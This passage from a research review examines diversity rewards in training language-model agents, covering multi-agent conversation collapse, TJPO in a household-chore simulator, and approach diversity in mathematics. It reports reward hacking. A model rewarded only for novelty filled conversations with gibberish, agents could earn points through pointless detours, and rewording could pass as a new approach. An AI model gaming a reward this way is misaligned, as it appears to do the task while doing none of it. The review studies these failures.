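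The experiment used one small model and ran each version of the bonus once. Still, GPT-5.2's counts for all three versions were below GRPO's three-run average by more than twice the standard deviation of GRPO's runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But people had checked GPT-5.2's verdicts only on solutions from untrained models, and it may be less accurate on solutions from models trained this way.

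### Conversations without a task

The correctness reward in mathematics at least discourages nonsense, but Kong and colleagues studied agents that had no assigned task and so no correct answers to find. They ran three conversations with each of five models. In each conversation, three copies of the model spoke in random order for 1,000 rounds. The instructions told the copies that they were in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and could do anything they wanted. Another model routed the messages, and each agent saw the latest rounds and some older ones retrieved from a memory.

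In the last 500 rounds, the text had an average cosine distance of only 0.192 from the first ten rounds. Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse, but the conversations moved away from their starting point and then stopped moving further, without returning to it. The evidence that the range of meanings shrank is more mixed. In samples of equal length, the Vendi Score, as a fraction of its maximum, fell only from 0.716 in the first third of the messages to 0.696 in the last third. A topic model, which groups texts by the words they contain instead of by embeddings, found a larger decline, from about 2.4 topics in each ten rounds to 1.6.

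Kong and colleagues compared their agents with humans, unlike the researchers who studied metaphors about time. They had groups of agents discuss six questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, then compared equal amounts of human and agent text. The average distance from the opening was 0.507 for the human discussions and 0.367 for the agents' discussions. By the Vendi Score, 20 consecutive passages of human text were as varied as 11.2 completely different ones, while 20 from the agents were as varied as 5.0.

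A Reddit thread has many more contributors than a group of three agents, and sorting its comments by time mixes separate branches of the discussion. Both could make the human text look more varied. Adjusting for the number of contributors reduced the gap in distance from 0.140 to 0.126 and the gap in the Vendi Score from 6.3 passages to 4.5, so group size probably explains only part of the result.

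The researchers then tried thirteen changes, most of them in conversations of 200 rounds. These included lengthening the messages, removing the memory, giving the agents personas, mixing different models, using models with fewer safety restrictions, varying the number of agents from one to ten, and inserting unrelated text every 30 rounds. None reliably kept the agents exploring new ideas.

Most conditions had only three conversations, however, so the tests could easily miss a modest benefit. An instruction not to repeat earlier topics increased the distance from the opening for all four models that received it, by 0.02 to 0.09, but none of the increases was statistically significant on its own. The instruction did not make separate conversations differ more from one another.

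### How a diversity reward produced nonsense

The exception was the diversity reward, which drove separate conversations apart only by filling each with its own nonsense. Kong and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters while it was conversing. At each turn the model wrote six candidate messages, and each earned (apart from a tiny constant that keeps the logarithms finite)

reward = 0.7 × log(1 − similarity to recent messages) + 0.3 × log(1 − similarity to the opening rounds)

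Recent messages were those from the last two rounds and those the other agents had just written. Training used a form of GRPO with the usual penalty for drift from the original model, but the reward did not depend on whether a message made sense.

A sensible reply with a similarity of 0.8 to recent messages and 0.7 to the opening rounds would earn −1.49, while a string of gibberish with a similarity of 0.2 to both would earn −0.22. Training therefore favors the gibberish unless the penalty for drift outweighs the difference.

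One conversation filled with variations on "next step" in English and Chinese, mixed with fragments of computer code. Another kept repeating the word "mathematical". The vocabulary soon stopped growing, but the average distance between conversations rose by 0.259. Each of the three conversations was also used to train a separate copy of the model, which was another reason for them to diverge.

The distance within conversations also seemed to improve, but mostly because of the initial breakdown, when the agents jumped to a different kind of text and then mostly stayed there. The increase was 0.403 when the researchers measured from the first ten rounds, but 0.094 and no longer statistically significant when they measured from rounds 11 to 20.

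Kong and colleagues had good reason to trust embedding distance in ordinary conversations. Two other language models rated 200 pairs of excerpts for similarity in meaning, without seeing the distances. Their ratings fell as the distance grew, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72. However, none of the excerpts came from the model trained for diversity, which had been trained on a similar measure and produced a different kind of text.

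This experiment tested one reward on one small model in three conversations, with no task and no outside information. It is strong evidence against rewarding distance alone, but weak evidence about Darling and other methods that also reward quality. It provides no evidence about agents that receive feedback from a real task.

### One model talking to itself

Kong and colleagues tested whether the agents' narrow range came from their influence on one another by removing the other agents and letting a single model continue from its own earlier messages for 200 rounds. Its text also moved away from the opening and then leveled off. The distance within a conversation did not differ significantly between monologues and groups of three for any of the four models. For two of the models, separate monologues were more alike than separate group conversations.

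This leveling off therefore does not require interaction. The researchers also altered the internal activity of a Llama model to make it less agreeable. This cut its preference for agreeable answers by 58% on a separate test but did not make its conversations more varied.

Fadel and colleagues also saw variety shrink among solo agents, though less than in groups. Rewarding agents for differing from one another therefore addresses only part of the problem if each agent would narrow its range alone. Changing which agents communicate with each other has the same limit.

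### Naming the differences that count

Fu and colleagues argue that general measures of variety do not specify which differences matter for a task. In their method, Trajectory-guided Joint Policy Optimization (TJPO), the designer chooses these differences in advance by writing a descriptor, a function that turns each attempt at a task into a short list of numbers. The reward depends only on how far apart these lists are.

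They tested it in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household chores. One descriptor records what share of the agent's moves went to each place in the house. An agent that goes to the countertop, the dresser and the cabinet has a share of 1/3 for each. One that goes to the toilet and then the cabinet has 1/2 for each of those. The distance between the two lists is

√((1/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3 − 1/2)² + (1/2)²) = 0.71

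An agent that visits the first three places in a different order, or explains its choices in different words, has a distance of 0 from the first agent.

The underlying algorithm is GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual actions taken in the same situation. TJPO calculates each attempt's average distance from the other seven in its group and standardizes these distances the way GRPO standardizes rewards. It then multiplies them by a weight λ and adds them to the advantages. Another version uses the determinant of a similarity matrix instead of average distance.

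If seven of eight attempts take one route and the eighth takes another, a bonus with λ = 0.3 raises the eighth attempt's advantage by about 0.79 and lowers each of the others' by 0.11. When all eight succeed, every advantage would be zero without the bonus, so the bonus makes the rarer route more likely. If only the eighth fails, its advantage before the bonus is about −2.65, and the bonus is too small to cancel that. But if all eight fail, the bonus reinforces the most unusual failure, as SetPO's bonus does.

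On 128 tasks with eight attempts each, TJPO raised the average distance between successful attempts from 0.086 to 0.132. Its success rate was 90.5%, compared with 91.6% for GiGPO. A descriptor based on the types of action, such as opening or cleaning, also increased the variety it measured, but success fell to 86.8%. Penalizing repeated words when the trained GiGPO model wrote its answers takes less compute, but it hardly changed the places the model visited.

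Agents can exploit the location score by making pointless detours. Adding an unnecessary stop at a shelf to the countertop route produces a distance of 0.29 from the same route without the stop. If training had encouraged such detours, successful attempts should have become longer. They averaged 9.2 steps with GiGPO, 9.7 with TJPO at λ = 0.3, and 8.1 at λ = 0.5. When the task was to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, the agent trained with GiGPO took the same route in seven of eight attempts. The agent trained with TJPO used three routes, one of which was shorter because it went straight to the toilet, where there was another spray bottle.

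### Whether the alternatives helped

To test whether such alternatives are useful, Fu and colleagues selected 15 tasks in which the agent could find a suitable object in either of two kinds of place. They ruled out each kind of place in turn, which made 30 cases, and ran each case eight times. In one condition, they told the agent to avoid the ruled-out places and counted an attempt as a success only if it obeyed. In the other, those places were unavailable, and the agent found out only when it tried to use one. They did no further training for these tests.

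| Condition | GiGPO | TJPO (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Instruction to avoid some places | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Some places unavailable | 77.9% | 85.4% |

TJPO succeeded in 20 more of the 240 attempts with an instruction and 18 more of the 240 with places unavailable, but failed in two more of the 120 ordinary attempts. The bonus did not measure success in a changed task, so these results are a kind of evidence that most diversity rewards lack. But the evidence is limited. Each method had only one training run, and the eight attempts at each case are not independent. If two or three of the 30 cases went from always failing to always succeeding, that would account for the 20 extra successes.

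The test's design also favored TJPO, because the researchers chose tasks with a known alternative and the disruptions affected location, the feature they had rewarded. They did not test whether varied locations help when a tool fails, or whether varied types of action help when a place is closed. The test involved a single agent, not a team that has to divide work or agree on an answer.

Lee and colleagues ran a test closer to a team's vote, comparing sets of solutions that differed only in how many approaches they covered. GPT-5.2 proposed distinct plans for each of 469 problems. Another model wrote solutions that followed particular plans, and the researchers built sets of 16 solutions from either one plan or four. Each entry in the table gives the percentage of problems solved with one approach, then with four.

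| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority vote | Best solution chosen by a scoring model | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1 → 64.9 | 67.0 → 72.7 | 81.7 → 86.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0 → 57.4 | 46.5 → 54.9 | 69.3 → 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 → 71.6 | 72.6 → 78.8 | 83.9 → 89.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with its own plans | 67.4 → 69.8 | 74.6 → 75.8 | 84.6 → 86.7 |

The individual solutions were equally accurate on average in both kinds of set, so the gain came from how the correct ones were distributed across sets. Suppose one plan works 90% of the time and another 10%. If four solutions all follow one plan picked at random, at least one is correct 67% of the time. If two solutions follow each plan, at least one is correct 99% of the time. Using several plans keeps the team from putting all its attempts into a bad one.

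This is good evidence that approach diversity can help both a vote and a search. But the comparison was with one plan chosen at random rather than with the model's ordinary solutions, where it might favor a plan that suits it. The gains were also much smaller when GPT-4o-mini had to think of its own plans, and its 1.2-point improvement with a scoring model was not statistically significant. The variety came from instructions, so these results show that having several approaches is useful but don't test a reward meant to produce them.

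Lee and colleagues also taught variety through examples. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on responses that solved each problem by three different approaches, and another on responses that presented one approach in three formats. On olympiad problems, the copy trained on different approaches got an average of 67.6% of the three solutions in each response right, compared with 55.5% for the other copy. On AIME problems the averages were 50.0% and 47.8%, but the first copy was slightly less likely to produce at least one right solution (56.7% against 58.3%).

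The benefit depended on whether the model could carry out the alternative approaches. On problems with alternatives the model could follow successfully, the benefit was 11.7 percentage points. On 30 problems whose alternatives worked only for a stronger model, it was 3.5 points and not statistically significant. A reward that pushes a weak model toward approaches it cannot complete may therefore increase variety without producing more correct answers.

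### What separates the failures from the success

DIVER and the judge-based reward gave bonuses only for right answers, while TJPO gave them to failed attempts too. Yet TJPO's variety was useful and DIVER's was mostly superficial, so rewarding correctness does not explain the difference. The lack of any quality reward does help explain the nonsense in Kong and colleagues' conversations, but the mathematics experiments show that adding one is not enough to make variety useful.

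A better explanation is that the tasks differ in what an agent has to do to raise the score. In ALFWorld, the software reads the agent's destinations from its commands, so rewording cannot make one route look like two. In mathematics, a formula, an encoder or another model scores the solution, and each of these can count a new presentation as a new approach. TJPO's feature also had a known connection to the task, since an agent that has practiced finding objects in several places can look elsewhere when one is closed.

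This explanation is plausible but untested. Fu and colleagues did not train a rival diversity reward, such as DQO, on the same chores, so any pressure to explore might have produced some of their gain. The measures also differed, because Lee and colleagues asked an independent judge to count approaches while Fu and colleagues counted completed tasks. Finally, a designer can name a useful feature only after working out which differences matter. A designer can easily list the places in a house, but no simple program can identify the approach a proof takes.

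### Replies in defense of diversity rewards

Defenders can argue that these rewards should be judged by how many problems a model solves, since that is their purpose, and not by how many approaches it uses. Lee and colleagues' results offer some support. Over three runs of the smaller model, the equation version of DIVER solved 29.3% of olympiad problems with a single answer, compared with 28.4% for GRPO. With 32 answers, the wording version reached 66.5% and GRPO 65.1%. The larger model's single-answer accuracy rose from 37.1% to 39.4% with the equation version. Even with the judge-based rewards, single-answer accuracy was 29.4% to 29.7%. A bonus may help a model explore during training even though the finished model uses few approaches. However, the gains are small, and DQO did not show them. Its single-answer accuracy was 25.8% over three runs.

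They can also object to counting approaches only among right solutions. Suppose an untrained model is right 25% of the time and divides its right solutions evenly between two approaches, while a trained model is always right but uses one of the approaches 90% of the time. The untrained model's right solutions are more varied, but in four attempts it has only a 14% chance of solving the problem by both approaches, compared with 34% for the trained model. A model with less varied right solutions can therefore find more working approaches in the same number of attempts. This is a fair defense of reinforcement learning in general, but a weaker defense of the diversity reward, because GRPO without one had similar accuracy and kept about as many approaches.

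The negative results do not rule out better rewards. Lee and colleagues describe training for approach diversity as an open problem and note that they tried judge-based rewards at only one model size. Kong and colleagues point out that they tested thirteen changes, but only one of many possible versions of each. Fu and colleagues treat the designer's choice of descriptor as the solution, since it makes explicit what the reward is supposed to vary. Their results support this for household chores in which location matters, but they acknowledge that different descriptors emphasize different behavior and that multi-agent settings remain to be tested.
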